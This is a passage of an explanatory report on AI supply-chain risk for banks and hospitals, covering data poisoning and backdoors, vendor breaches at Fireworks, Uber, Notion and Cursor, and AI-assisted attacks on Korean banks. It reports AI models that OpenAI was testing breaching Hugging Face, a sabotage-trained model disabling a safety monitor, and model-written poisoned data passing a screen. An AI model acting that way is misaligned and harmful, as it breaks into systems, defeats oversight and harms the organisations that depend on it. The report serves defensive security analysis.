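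The intruder started on the server that processed the dataset, gained control of the underlying machine, collected credentials for cloud services and computing clusters, and moved into several internal clusters over a weekend. It accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The intruder was a group of AI models that OpenAI was testing, as the company acknowledged in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*.

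Hugging Face reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models, datasets or apps, and said it had verified that its own container images and published packages were clean. When it published the disclosure, it was still assessing whether the intruder had reached any partner or customer data. It closed the two weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced the affected credentials. It also advised users to replace their access tokens as a precaution.

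That advice matters to firms that only download models, because a publisher's token can allow uploads. A thief with such a token could replace a model under the publisher's real name, and the bank's inference provider would then fetch the altered file from the correct address. Nothing in the disclosure suggests that this happened.

A vendor's staff may open a dataset from a stranger without checking it, even if they would hesitate to run a stranger's program. Some loading tools run code that comes with the data, so opening a dataset can carry the same risk.

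### Models trained to misbehave

Training adjusts a model so that its replies resemble the examples it receives, so someone who can add or alter examples can influence the replies. Security researchers call this data poisoning. To create a backdoor, an attacker plants examples that always pair the behaviour they want with an unusual word or phrase, which the model may learn as the trigger.

An attacker could do this at several points in the bank's supply chain. The model's publisher trained it on text that strangers wrote. The vendor may then fine-tune the model, which means adapting it to banking with a smaller set of examples, some of which come from the data company. Staff at the labelling contractor decide which replies count as good. Customers write their side of every transcript that the vendor later reuses.

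An attacker may not need a trigger. Fine-tuning a model on narrow bad examples, such as buggy code or wrong medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) tested which examples are responsible by estimating how much each one contributes to a model's later behaviour. Training on one selected 5% of the bad examples produced harmful answers up to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for a different 5%. An auditor who reads a random sample of a purchased dataset could easily see many of the less influential examples and few of the most influential ones.

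### How much poison an attack needs

Experiments mostly suggest that large models do not dilute small amounts of poisoned training data. In tests on models trained from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), 250 poisoned documents were enough for the attack to work at every size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. If the required number stays roughly constant, an attacker needs to place only a few hundred documents where a developer will collect them, regardless of how much other text the developer collects.

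*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* tested poisoning during fine-tuning on 24 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models were significantly more susceptible and learned harmful behaviour even from very little exposure to it. A buyer who chooses a larger model for its better performance may also get one that is more vulnerable to poisoning.

Experiments differ on whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* describes an attack that made models praise Catholicism more warmly when a prompt mentioned Ronald Reagan. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked just as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, which suggested to the researchers that the share of poisoned examples mattered, not the count. The attack failed when they tried to make a model express love for Reagan whenever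 Catholicism came up. The required amount of poison probably depends on the attack, so a vendor can't set a safe limit, either as a number or as a percentage.

Reading the data may not reveal the poison either. Work published by Anthropic showed that when a model that prefers owls generates sequences of numbers, another model trained on those numbers can come to prefer owls too, although the data contains no reference to owls. This works only if both models started from the same base model, which restricts attackers, but less so when many vendors adapt the same few public models.

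### Clean data that strengthens the poison

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which adding clean data strengthens poison. The usual assumption has been that clean data weakens poison or, at worst, has no effect on it.

Researchers told Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, to answer only in German, and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for users with other names or no name. After training on the combined lists, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't.

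| What the poison teaches | Model | Poison alone | Mixed with clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering Michael in German | Qwen3-8B | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answering Michael in German | Gemma-3-4b-it | 0% | 98.7% |
| Answering Michael like someone from the 19th century | Qwen3-8B | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Misaligned answers under one particular instruction | Qwen3-8B | 6.7% | 15.7% |
| Reading a digit with a white corner patch as a 7 | Small image classifier | 9.8% | 60.5% |

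Longer training doesn't explain the result, because training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture still produced no German. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists raised German answers to at most 4%. When the researchers kept the total at 30,000 lists and varied the share of poison, German answers peaked at 58.7% with 30% poison and fell to zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned. Gemma, however, did learn to answer in German from 100,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones, reaching 74% in one run.

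The researchers explain the effect with a simple regression model, in which *a* is the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and *b* is the part it attributes to the trigger. Every poisoned example contains both the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name Michael), so the poisoned examples alone show only that *a* + *b* = 1. Training methods that favour small adjustments then assign most of the behaviour to the task. If someone later asks Michael's question about holidays, the task is missing, so little or none of the behaviour appears.

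The clean examples contain the task without the trigger or the behaviour, so they push *a* towards 0, and *b* has to rise towards 1 to account for the poisoned examples. The name alone is then enough to produce the behaviour, whatever the question is about.

The vendor could therefore miss the attack even if it tests the data company's dataset before using it. A trial model trained on that dataset alone might show nothing wrong, and the vendor could then create the backdoor itself by training on the dataset combined with its own clean transcripts. A trial on the full mixture would be better, but it would reveal the backdoor only if the testers' questions included the trigger, which they don't know.

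The effect depends on fairly specific conditions. It was strongest when the clean examples closely matched the poisoned ones in task and format, and unrelated data did not produce it. The German experiment also needed a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples. Both language models were small, and answering in German is a harmless stand-in for worse behavior. Misaligned answers rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, a much smaller change than the others in the table. But that experiment kept the total at 970 examples, so the mixture with 20% poisoned examples produced more misaligned answers than five times as many poisoned examples alone.

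### Screening the data and testing the model

Developers commonly use software to screen training data for harmful content. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that a Claude model wrote data that passed such a screen and still made a small research model misaligned, when it could practise against the screen and had enough attempts. The test was designed to favour the attacker, and the screen resembled only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The result still suggests that a vendor should not treat passing a screen as sufficient evidence that its data is safe, particularly if outsiders can buy or copy the screening tool.

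Testing the finished model works well when the misbehaviour is blatant. In January 2026 Anthropic described an audit that identified three models trained for overt sabotage and did not flag two harmless ones. One of the three, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, disabled the monitor's detection functions instead. The researchers left subtler sabotage for later work.

A backdoor is much harder to find. Suppose one customer question in 10,000 contains the trigger, and the vendor tests the assistant with 3,000 questions drawn at random from real chats. The chance that any of them contains the trigger is about 26%. The vendor could run more tests, but the assistant may answer 3,000 real questions in an afternoon, and an attacker can type the trigger at any time.

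Further training can sometimes repair a model. In one set of experiments, 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the general misalignment that training on insecure code had caused. But it is difficult to know when such a repair is complete. Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which models trained in a way meant to prevent misalignment could still misbehave when a prompt resembled their training.

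None of the studies and incident reports cited here documents an attack on a bank, insurer or hospital through a backdoored model. Researchers made every trained backdoor described above. Nguyen and colleagues examined the warnings on 289 flagged models that appear in ordinary program code and found none for a backdoor. In the database, "backdoor" means a hidden change to a model's structure, so a scan could miss a backdoor that was trained into a model without changing its structure.

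This lack of reports is less reassuring than a lack of reports about stolen passwords would be, because a bank whose assistant occasionally gave out a wrong telephone number would probably blame an ordinary AI mistake and might never ask who had trained the model. Still, an attacker who wants customer records has easier methods, and the password-stealing script in the fake Privacy Filter needed no machine learning.

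### What a signature proves

A publisher can sign a model much as it would a software release, by hashing the files and signing the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. A hash on the download page offers less assurance because the attacker may have supplied it, as with the LiteLLM packages.

Signing would protect the bank's inference provider against a replaced file. If the intruder at Hugging Face had altered public models, the models would no longer have matched signatures made with keys the publishers kept elsewhere. The provider would have to check the signatures, though, and the usage patterns Nguyen and colleagues found suggest that few projects do.

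The provider would also have to know whose signature to expect. The publisher of the fake Privacy Filter could have signed its own files, and the signature would have been valid even though it was not OpenAI's. The publisher also needs to sign the whole folder. Arif and colleagues note that publishers often sign or hash model files but leave templates and settings unprotected, so a signature on the model alone would remain valid after someone had tampered with the templates or settings.

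A signature doesn't show what the files do. A signed pickle file can run malicious commands as easily as an unsigned one, and anyone who steals the publisher's private key can sign any file in the publisher's name. Signatures also don't reveal poisoned training data. A company that unknowingly trained a model on 250 poisoned documents would sign it in good faith, and customers who checked the signature would find it genuine.

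## AI vendors that hold customers' keys and data

The hypothetical bank could verify every package and model file in its assistant and still have customers' records stolen. An attacker who takes over the software vendor can read the transcripts kept there and use the vendor's token to look up transactions. The bank's systems will accept the token because it is genuine.

Some vendors hold keys that a customer has entered into a settings page, and others hold copies of the customer's files. A vendor may also have a standing connection to the customer's accounts, often through a standard called OAuth. An employee clicks "allow" once, and the vendor's program gets a token that lets it keep reading her email or her company's sales database. When she logs in herself, her company can require a second proof of identity, such as a code from her phone. The program can't provide such a code, so a thief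 with its token usually doesn't face that check.

AI vendors have reasons to ask customers for extensive data and access. A provider adapting a model to a bank's customers needs examples of their chats. Testing whether the model can look up a transaction requires a key to a system that holds transactions. Engineers investigating a bad answer need a record of everything the model read. One provider may do all this for thousands of companies.

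### Two break-ins at Fireworks AI

Fireworks AI, an inference provider with more than 10,000 customers, runs open models, whose weights anyone can download, and sells tools for adapting and testing them. On 6 October 2026, it found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The intruder had accessed environment variables (settings a program reads when it starts) in some customers' model evaluation jobs. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), which draws on the company's bulletins, reports that these included keys and tokens those customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks wrote at the time that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or inference traffic.

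In an update a month later, on 9 November, Fireworks reported that the intruder had also reached account and billing information and, for a limited set of customers, datasets and incomplete model weights. A customer that relied on the first bulletin might have replaced its keys without ever checking whether the intruder had reached its datasets.

By then there had been a second break-in. The outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines had a security incident on 23 October. The next day, an intruder reached the machines through that company and ran an unauthorised program, which exposed more customer data (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). A person familiar with the matter said tens of thousands of files were involved, some containing customer data (Claims Journal, 2026, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks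 AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*).

A cloud company in that position would be three contracts away from the hypothetical bank. It could easily be left off a list of the companies behind the bank's assistant because it hosted development machines, not the live service.

Fireworks linked the early October breach to a criminal group that practises LLMjacking, stealing access to language models and reselling it while the victim pays the bill. Greig quotes Mandiant, Google's incident response unit, on cases in which the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a day and reached $1 million at some organisations. It is less certain who carried out the second break-in. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) treats both as stages of one attack, but Claims Journal reports that Fireworks gave no information about who was responsible for the later one. By mid-November, Fireworks had also not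 explained how its internal credentials were first exposed.

### What Uber and Notion lost

Uber, the software company Notion and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, have each traced an incident of their own to Fireworks.

| | Uber | Notion | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the data was | Cloud storage that Uber had set up for its provider | Fireworks' systems | A storage bucket that Cursor shared with Fireworks |
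| What the intruder reached | Driving licence images and details | Transcripts of AI chats | Records of coding agents' work, with some credentials in them |
| Scale | 149,346 people | Under 1% of workspaces | Up to 5,000 users offered a tampered extension |
| Dates | Fireworks gave notice on 9 October; Uber's notices date from 10 November | Fireworks gave notice on 2 November; Notion contacted customers on 9 November | Cursor announced the tampered extension on 29 October and traced it to Fireworks on 13 November |

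Uber had created the storage for its provider's work. On 7 October an intruder used the provider's credentials to access images of driving licences, along with the names, addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers extracted from them. The provider warned Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. After investigating, Uber determined on 13 October that the intruder had accessed personal data, according to Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers’ License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026), which carries a Reuters report.

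Uber's notice did not name the provider, but Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers* (2026) reports that Uber confirmed it was Fireworks. The article counts at least 7,870 victims from notices in three states. Uber gave a national total about nineteen times as high in a filing in Texas on 13 November.

Uber's cloud security team was monitoring the storage but received no alert. Lazzaroni's *Uber : les données sensibles de près de 150 000 personnes exposées* (2026), drawing on Uber's filing in Iowa, explains that the intruder used valid credentials and a route Uber had already authorised for the provider. The theft from the hypothetical bank would be hard to notice for the same reason. Uber had limited the damage in one respect, because the credentials gave no access to its other systems (CyberSec24, *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records*, 2026).

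Fireworks discovered the misuse of its credentials on 6 October and began to contain it, but the intruder got into Uber's storage on 7 October, and Uber heard about it on 9 October. Fireworks may not have known on the first day which customers were in danger. Still, warning all of them immediately might have given Uber time to close the storage.

Notion learned of its losses in stages, according to the timeline in its *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On the evening of 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which proved to be synthetic test data. Notion disconnected its systems by the next morning, and on 4 November it deleted everything it had at Fireworks. On 6 November Fireworks said that the intruders might also have reached customer data, and on 8 November it confirmed which dataset they had accessed.

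That dataset contained transcripts of customers' chats with Notion's AI. Notion had sent them to Fireworks to classify for Insights, a feature that helps companies understand how they use AI. For the vast majority of the workspaces involved, only the text of a chat could show who had written it or where it came from. Notion advised affected customers to replace any password or key pasted into a chat. Deleting the data at Fireworks was sensible but did not remove copies the intruders had already made.

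### How one key led to a tampered extension

The attack on Cursor involved much more than the theft of files. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces it to an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and that Fireworks exposed. The key gave read-only access to a storage bucket the two companies shared, so its holder could copy the contents but not change them.

The bucket held step-by-step records of coding agents' work, mostly from 2025. They came from users who had not turned on Cursor's Privacy Mode, and Cursor was allowed to train models on them. Agents often use passwords and keys to work on a company's systems, and full session records can include them. Cursor had not removed all of these credentials, and those it missed affected fewer than 0.01% of its customers.

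*Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential* (Rojas, 2026) describes how the attacker used credentials from the records to reach some of the internal services Cursor used. Data from an internal system contained another credential, which let the attacker change the cache of ready-made copies from which Cursor's marketplace delivers extensions. The attacker had started with a key that could only read one bucket and, after obtaining two more sets of credentials, could send software to Cursor's users.

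On 29 October the attacker put tampered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into the cache under its genuine identifier. They were available from about 2:27 am to 1:35 pm Pacific time, and Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users received one. Those users were not careless, since they had requested the right extension from the usual marketplace. Anthropic's own releases were clean, and so was Open VSX, the public registry behind the cache. An editor that required Anthropic's signature should have rejected the copies.

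The extension tried to add the attackers' key to the user's machine, switch on remote login and keep a connection open to the attackers' server, retrying about once a minute. The remote login failed on most machines because the extension lacked administrator rights and its code contained errors. A mistake by the attackers also helped the victims of the LiteLLM attack. The extension still planted the key, sent details of the machine to the attackers and left behind scripts that kept running after the user uninstalled it. Cursor's *Security notice* therefore advised affected users to remove those scripts separately and replace every credential the machine could reach.

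David points out that no public statement confirms a single intrusion behind the incidents at Uber, Notion and Cursor. The incident at the cloud company cannot explain all three, because the intruder was in Uber's storage on 7 October, more than two weeks earlier. The theft from Uber must therefore have come from the earlier problem with Fireworks' credentials. Fireworks first warned Notion after the incident at the cloud company, which suggests a connection but does not prove one. Cursor's key could have leaked in either incident.

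### What other vendors held

OpenAI's customers lost relatively little in November 2025, when an attacker exported data from Mixpanel, an analytics company that measured visits to OpenAI's website for developers. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) lists names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers among the data. Mixpanel held no passwords, keys or chats, so OpenAI saw no need for customers to replace their passwords or keys. The main danger was convincing fake emails. Mixpanel noticed the attacker on 9 November and gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November. OpenAI told the public a day later and stopped using Mixpanel. A bank whose programmers had OpenAI accounts could have been in that dataset without having heard of Mixpanel.

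Braintrust, whose platform helps companies monitor AI models, stored the keys that its customers use to reach other services. After a security incident in May 2026, it asked every customer to replace those keys, although it knew of only one affected customer, according to TechCrunch's *AI evaluation startup Braintrust confirms breach*. The precaution was probably right, even though it meant a lot of work for thousands of people, because copying a key leaves no mark on the original and Braintrust was still investigating the cause.

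Salesloft's Drift, a chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential buyers, had standing connections to many of its customers' databases at Salesforce, the sales software company. In August 2025 attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift to copy records from those databases. They then searched the records for cloud keys and passwords that customers' staff had written into support tickets and notes. Google's threat researchers estimated that more than 700 organisations might have lost data. Palo Alto Networks, whose investigators Fireworks hired a year later, was among the victims despite its expertise in security.

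An AI vendor can have a standing connection to a company without the company's approval. According to intelligibberish's *AI Security Roundup* (2026), an employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, used an AI productivity tool from Context.ai. Attackers took OAuth tokens from Context.ai, entered the employee's Google account and went on to Vercel's internal systems, where they decrypted settings that belonged to some of Vercel's customers. The breach at Context.ai reportedly began when one of its employees downloaded cheating scripts for the children's game Roblox. Vercel (2026) confirmed unauthorised access to some of its internal systems and did not close the incident until October. If a bank had been in Vercel's position, its purchasing department might have had no record of Context.ai.

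### Security certificates

Banks and hospitals often ask a vendor for a SOC 2 report before they sign a contract. For this report, an outside auditor checks the vendor's security measures against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the measures were suitably designed on a specific date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. Many vendors also have an ISO 27001 certificate, which confirms that they manage security through a defined process.

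Such a report is useful evidence that a vendor follows routine security practices. The auditor may test, for example, whether the vendor cancels the accounts of people who leave. But the auditor examines a sample of past activity, and a thief could still get in later with a single working credential. Fireworks advertised SOC 2 compliance well before October 2026.

The vendor also decides which system the audit report describes, and it may leave its own suppliers' controls out of the examination, which auditors call a carve-out. A report on a live inference service could therefore omit the development machines and cover nothing inside the company that hosts them. The second break-in at Fireworks came by such a route. A careful reader at the bank would check the system description and the list of excluded suppliers before reading the auditor's opinion.

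Some of the weaknesses were on the customers' side, so an examination of Fireworks would not have found them. Cursor had left credentials in the records it shared, and Uber had put the licence images in its own storage. SOC 2 reports usually list controls that the vendor expects customers to operate, and a bank that doesn't read the report will not know what they are.

These cases show that a vendor with a valid certificate can still have a serious breach, so checking for a certificate can't replace asking what the vendor holds. They don't show that certificates are worthless. Testing that would require comparing breaches at vendors with and without certificates, and a handful of well-known incidents isn't enough to do so.

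### Promises of zero data retention

Under a promise of zero data retention, an inference provider discards prompts and replies once it has produced an answer. This can greatly reduce the amount of data an intruder can steal. If the bank's customers have 20,000 chats a day and the provider keeps them for 30 days, an intruder could copy 600,000 chats at once. If the provider keeps nothing, an intruder who has access for two days must capture chats as they are processed and gets 40,000 at most.

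According to 杨, Fireworks applied zero retention by default to its inference service and two other products, and found no evidence that prompts or replies had leaked from them. The zero-retention promise may well have held, but it didn't cover everything customers kept at Fireworks, and the intruders found secrets, datasets and unfinished model weights.

A customer's chat with an assistant is inference traffic while the model is answering. If the company later collects a month of chats and sends them in a batch to be classified, those chats may become a stored dataset under different rules. Notion's transcripts came from such classification jobs. Someone at the bank who remembers only that "the provider keeps no prompts" could easily believe that the provider has no chats either.

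Zero retention also does not limit a vendor's access to data stored elsewhere. Uber's licence images were in Uber's own storage, and Cursor's records were in a bucket that Cursor shared. The stolen keys would have given access to both even if Fireworks had deleted everything on its own machines every night.

A promise to delete data binds only the company that makes it. In the invented bank's supply chain, the inference provider might discard each prompt within seconds while the software vendor keeps the transcript for a year and the labelling contractor reads a sample of it. The bank also can't observe the deletion from outside. It has to rely on the contract or an audit, and a forgotten debugging log can go unnoticed despite both.

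### What carries over to banks and hospitals

Most of the named victims are technology companies, which may adopt young AI vendors sooner and share data more freely, so the cases can't show how often the same thing would happen to a bank or hospital. A Fireworks spokesperson named Notion and Cursor among the customers it was helping but didn't name the others, which may or may not include regulated firms. Mandiant, however, says it has handled LLMjacking this year in sectors that include financial services.

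The method of attack does not depend on the industry. A bank could plausibly suffer a loss like Uber's, because banks collect images of driving licences and passports when they open accounts, and many would like a model to read them. A loss like Cursor's is nearly as plausible, because a bank's programmers may use coding agents on systems that process payments, and a record of such a session could contain the password to a payment database.

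A bank or hospital can also lose data in such a breach without buying anything from the breached company. If a hospital's planning team uses Notion, its chats may go to Notion's inference provider. The hospital would learn of a theft only after the provider had told Notion and Notion had worked out whose chats were stolen. That took a week in November, even though Notion acted quickly.

Removing names from data protects patients less than it protects most software users. Notion could reasonably take some comfort from the chats having no identifying label. But a conversation that mentions a rare disease, a small town and a surgery date can identify a patient even without one. The patient also can't change her diagnosis the way she could change a stolen password.

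Regulated firms may also find it harder to respond as the victims did. Uber cut its connections to Fireworks, Cursor moved all its inference traffic elsewhere, and Notion switched off a feature that customers could do without for a few weeks. If a hospital cut off an AI service that its doctors rely on to draft their notes, it would have to find extra hours for that work the same afternoon.

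## Managed service providers and other outsourced operators

The managed service provider that runs the hypothetical bank's IT accounts has far more access than any of the bank's AI vendors. Its work has nothing to do with AI, but someone who takes over one of its accounts can reach the assistant along with everything else.

### What a provider can do inside a client's network

Most providers maintain their clients' computers with a remote management tool. The provider installs a small program on each machine. The program runs with very high privileges, checks in regularly with a central server and carries out any commands waiting there. A technician can select 300 machines from a list and queue an update that installs on all of them without supervision.

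Technicians at managed service providers use administrator accounts, which can add users, open mailboxes and change security settings. Some providers share one such account among several technicians because setting up a separate login for every technician at every client is tedious. The client's logs then show which account made a change but not which person, so an intruder using the account can be mistaken for a technician.

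If the bank's provider has 40 clients with 150 machines each, anyone who signs in to its management console as a senior technician can run a program on all 6,000 machines. The clients' security software may not stop it, because providers often exempt the management tool from scans. Many providers also manage backups, so the same account might be able to delete the copies a client would need after a ransomware attack.

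In July 2021, criminals using the REvil ransomware attacked VSA, a remote management tool made by the American company Kaseya. Many managed service providers ran VSA on their own servers. A flaw let the attackers get past the login without a password, and they sent the ransomware to the providers' clients disguised as an update. Kaseya estimated that the attack reached fewer than 60 of its direct customers and up to 1,500 businesses further down the supply chain. The Swedish grocery chain Coop was not a Kaseya customer, but one of its suppliers was, and Coop closed hundreds of shops because its tills stopped working.

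### The Korean asset managers

In September 2025 the ransomware group Qilin began publishing files from South Korean asset managers. On 22 September, Lokmat Times' *Data from 20 private equity funds leaked in hacking attack* (2025), which carries a Yonhap news agency report, put the number of firms at around 20. Most were small or medium-sized. Qilin claimed to have tax documents, employee data and investors' personal information.

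The security company Bitdefender noticed the campaign because South Korea suddenly became the second most-targeted country in its monthly ransomware count, with 25 victims. Qilin accounted for the whole increase. Bitdefender's *The Korean Leaks* divides the main campaign into three waves of posts on Qilin's leak site, where the group names its victims and shows samples of their files to make them pay.

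| Dates in 2025 | Firms named | What the posts threatened |
|---|---|---|
| 14 September | 10 | Evidence of stock market manipulation, and the names of politicians and businessmen |
| 17 to 19 September | 9 | Serious damage to the whole Korean stock market |
| 28 September to 4 October | 9 | The same in the first four posts, then ordinary demands on single firms |

Bitdefender counted 33 victims, 28 of which were still on the site when it wrote. Qilin had removed four posts, which is unusual because posts normally stay up even after a victim pays. The few posts that gave the size of the theft add up to more than a million files and 2 terabytes of data.

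So many similar victims in three weeks suggested a common cause. Bitdefender thought a breach at a shared supplier was most likely, but also considered a flaw in software that all the firms used and a batch of stolen passwords. On 23 September the Korea JoongAng Daily reported that one Korean IT company managed systems for the affected firms. CybersecAsia identifies the company as GJTec and writes that it had privileged remote access to the servers of more than 20 asset managers.

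The evidence for a shared provider is good, but how the attackers used that provider is less clear. Yonhap's sources described a cloud server that the IT company maintained and the funds used. If the funds kept their files there, the attackers could have copied everything from that server without entering any fund's own network. If the attackers used the provider's remote access, they would have had to move from the provider into each fund's systems. To prevent a repeat, a fund needs to know which happened, because tighter control of remote logins would help only in the second case. Bitdefender also does not explain how the attackers got into the provider. They may still have used a software flaw or a stolen password to do so, even though Bitdefender rejected both as explanations for the whole campaign.

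The attackers' identity is uncertain too. Qilin supplies ransomware to outside hackers, known as affiliates, who carry out the attacks and keep most of the money. Moonstone Sleet, a group tied to North Korea, became an affiliate in early 2025, and Bitdefender calls its involvement in the Korean campaign "both plausible and probable". The argument rests mainly on the choice of targets and on a quiet period before the campaign that could have been preparation. Qilin's threat in August to send a report on a Korean construction firm's documents to "Comrade Kim Jong-un" is weak evidence of who broke in, because Bitdefender's analysis of the language suggests that Qilin's core team wrote the posts.

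Nothing in Bitdefender's account involves an AI system. The funds had outsourced their servers, as small financial firms have done for decades. Korea's Financial Services Commission met security chiefs from every part of the financial sector on 23 September to discuss the recent breaches (*FSC Holds Meeting on Strengthening Capacity and Resilience against Cyberattacks*, 2025).

### Korean banks and their loan agents

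A year later, attackers reached much larger Korean institutions through systems meant for outside workers and sales staff. Korean banks find some borrowers through loan agents, who collect applications on the banks' behalf. Shinhan Bank had a page on its mobile website where these agents could check the progress of their clients' applications.

Herald Economy's *대출모집인 전용 서비스 ‘보안 구멍’…신한은행 정보유출 원인* (2026) reports that the attacker studied how Shinhan Bank's page for loan agents exchanged data with the bank and found a way around the identity check. The attacker then repeatedly entered random customer numbers and similar values until records came back, and used those records to fetch phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. The theft affected about 25,000 customers and included 66 resident registration numbers, Korea's national identity numbers.

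Shinhan disclosed the breach on 1 October 2026, and two other large banks followed the next day (Lee, 2026, *Shinhan, Kookmin, Hana data breaches fuel concerns over AI-powered cyberattacks*).

| Bank | System the attackers entered | Customers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Shinhan | Application-status page for loan agents | About 25,000 |
| KB Kookmin | Mobile system for employees | 119 |
| Hana | Sales support system | 89 |

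BNK Financial Group lost the details of 11 outsourced workers. Woori Bank and NH NongHyup Bank reported attacks but no leaks.

By 5 October, seven firms had reported leaks affecting more than 67,000 people (Park, 2026, *AI-powered attacks on banks expose technological lag in Korea's financial cyber defenses*). Most of the victims were customers of the four firms not in the table, as the three banks listed there account for only about 25,200. By 14 October, the count had reached 16 firms and about 100,000 records (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). Regulators had found no sign that account or card numbers were among the leaked records.

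These attacks differ from the one on the asset managers because the attack on Shinhan did not require a supplier's system to fail. One Korean professor said the attackers' software targeted servers run by partner companies, but the loan agents' page belonged to the bank itself. Shinhan had given outsiders access through this page and secured it less well than its customer app. A lack of money is an unlikely explanation, since Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana together spent nearly 124 billion won (about $92 million) on information security in the previous year.

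Early reports also suggested credential stuffing, in which attackers try passwords stolen from one service on many others. That may have happened at some of the firms, but it does not fit the account of Shinhan's breach very well, since an attacker who can bypass the identity check does not need a loan agent's password.

By 8 October, regulators had inspected 555 financial firms and found deficiencies at 130 (23.4%). Common problems were missing security updates, poor oversight of systems their makers no longer supported, a lack of round-the-clock monitoring, and weak login and permission checks on external systems. Pape (2026), in *AI-linked hacks hit Korean banks through loan-agent sites*, likewise describes the apparent failures as lapses in ordinary cyber hygiene.

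### What is known about the attackers' use of AI

Investigators found traces of a program called ARTEX on a server they think the attackers used. ARTEX is a free tool that a Chinese security engineer published in 2026. It connects to a large language model and tests a network for weaknesses, choosing what to try next based on what it has already found. Its download page includes a warning not to run it against real websites.

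Stronger evidence came from the security company CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026), published on 7 October, which drew on servers connected with the campaign and records of the attacker's sessions with AI coding tools. According to *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, the attacker used ARTEX and Anthropic's Claude Code, and asked Claude where criminals usually sell stolen Korean data. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, also lists DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 among the models used. Users can connect Claude Code to other companies' models, so the attacker's use of it does not show which model did most of the work.

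It is therefore reasonably well established that someone behind the campaign used AI tools. It is not established that the same attacker hit all 16 firms, and regulators were still investigating that in mid-October. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, reports President Lee Jae Myung's view that signs had emerged of AI agents in at least some of the attacks, and calls the incidents the first known example of AI agents hacking the financial sector.

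How much the software did without help is also unclear. Lim Jong-in of Korea University argued in Lee (2026), *How AI emerged as new threat in Korea's bank hacking crisis*, that people would need weeks or months to plan attacks on this scale. Speed alone is weak evidence, because criminals have long used simple scripts to try passwords and guess customer numbers. An AI agent would save more time earlier, when finding a neglected page at each firm and working out how to get past its login. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers described the case as one person using agents to attack many targets quickly, which seems a better description than an AI acting alone.

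CrowdStrike believes with moderate confidence that the attacker is probably a Chinese speaker who wanted money. It also found a CV that the attacker had asked Claude to write, with personal details that pointed to a 26-year-old in Guangdong province. CrowdStrike could not confirm the link (Stanciuc, 2026, *CrowdStrike links South Korean bank breaches to AI tools*), and a man who answered the phone number in its report said he knew nothing about it. Lim warned against blaming China merely because the tool was Chinese, since anyone can download it.

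### Persuading the help desk

An attacker can sometimes get into an employee's account by phoning the company's help desk and impersonating her. The attacker claims to have a new phone and to be unable to log in. If the technician resets the employee's password and registers the attacker's phone to receive her login codes, the attacker can sign in as her.

Outsourcing a help desk can make it easier for a caller to impersonate an employee. A technician who answers calls for a dozen companies won't recognise the employee's voice, and may have a target for how quickly to finish each call. The caller can find names and job titles on LinkedIn.

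The cleaning-products company Clorox described such an attack when it sued its help-desk provider, Cognizant, in a California court in July 2025. According to the complaint, a criminal phoned the help desk on 11 August 2023 and asked for a password, and the technician gave him one without checking his identity. The complaint says that technicians also reset the account's multi-factor authentication, and that the caller then did the same with the account of an IT security employee.

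Clorox took systems offline and processed orders by hand. Its sales for the quarter fell by 20%, which it attributed largely to the attack, and it put its total damages at $380 million. Cognizant replied that Clorox had hired it for a narrow set of help-desk services, not to manage its security. Clorox's complaint gives only its side, although it quotes from recordings of the calls. The dispute shows how a firm can outsource password resets without anyone clearly taking responsibility for its security.

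A bank's help desk does the same work as Clorox's, though Clorox is not a regulated firm, and financial firms face criminals who specialise in targeting help desks. Scattered Spider, a loose group of mostly English-speaking hackers, has often called help desks as part of its attacks. CrowdStrike's *Now Live* reports that the group resumed aggressive ransomware attacks on insurers in 2025 after a significant pause.

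### Outside companies that hold customer records

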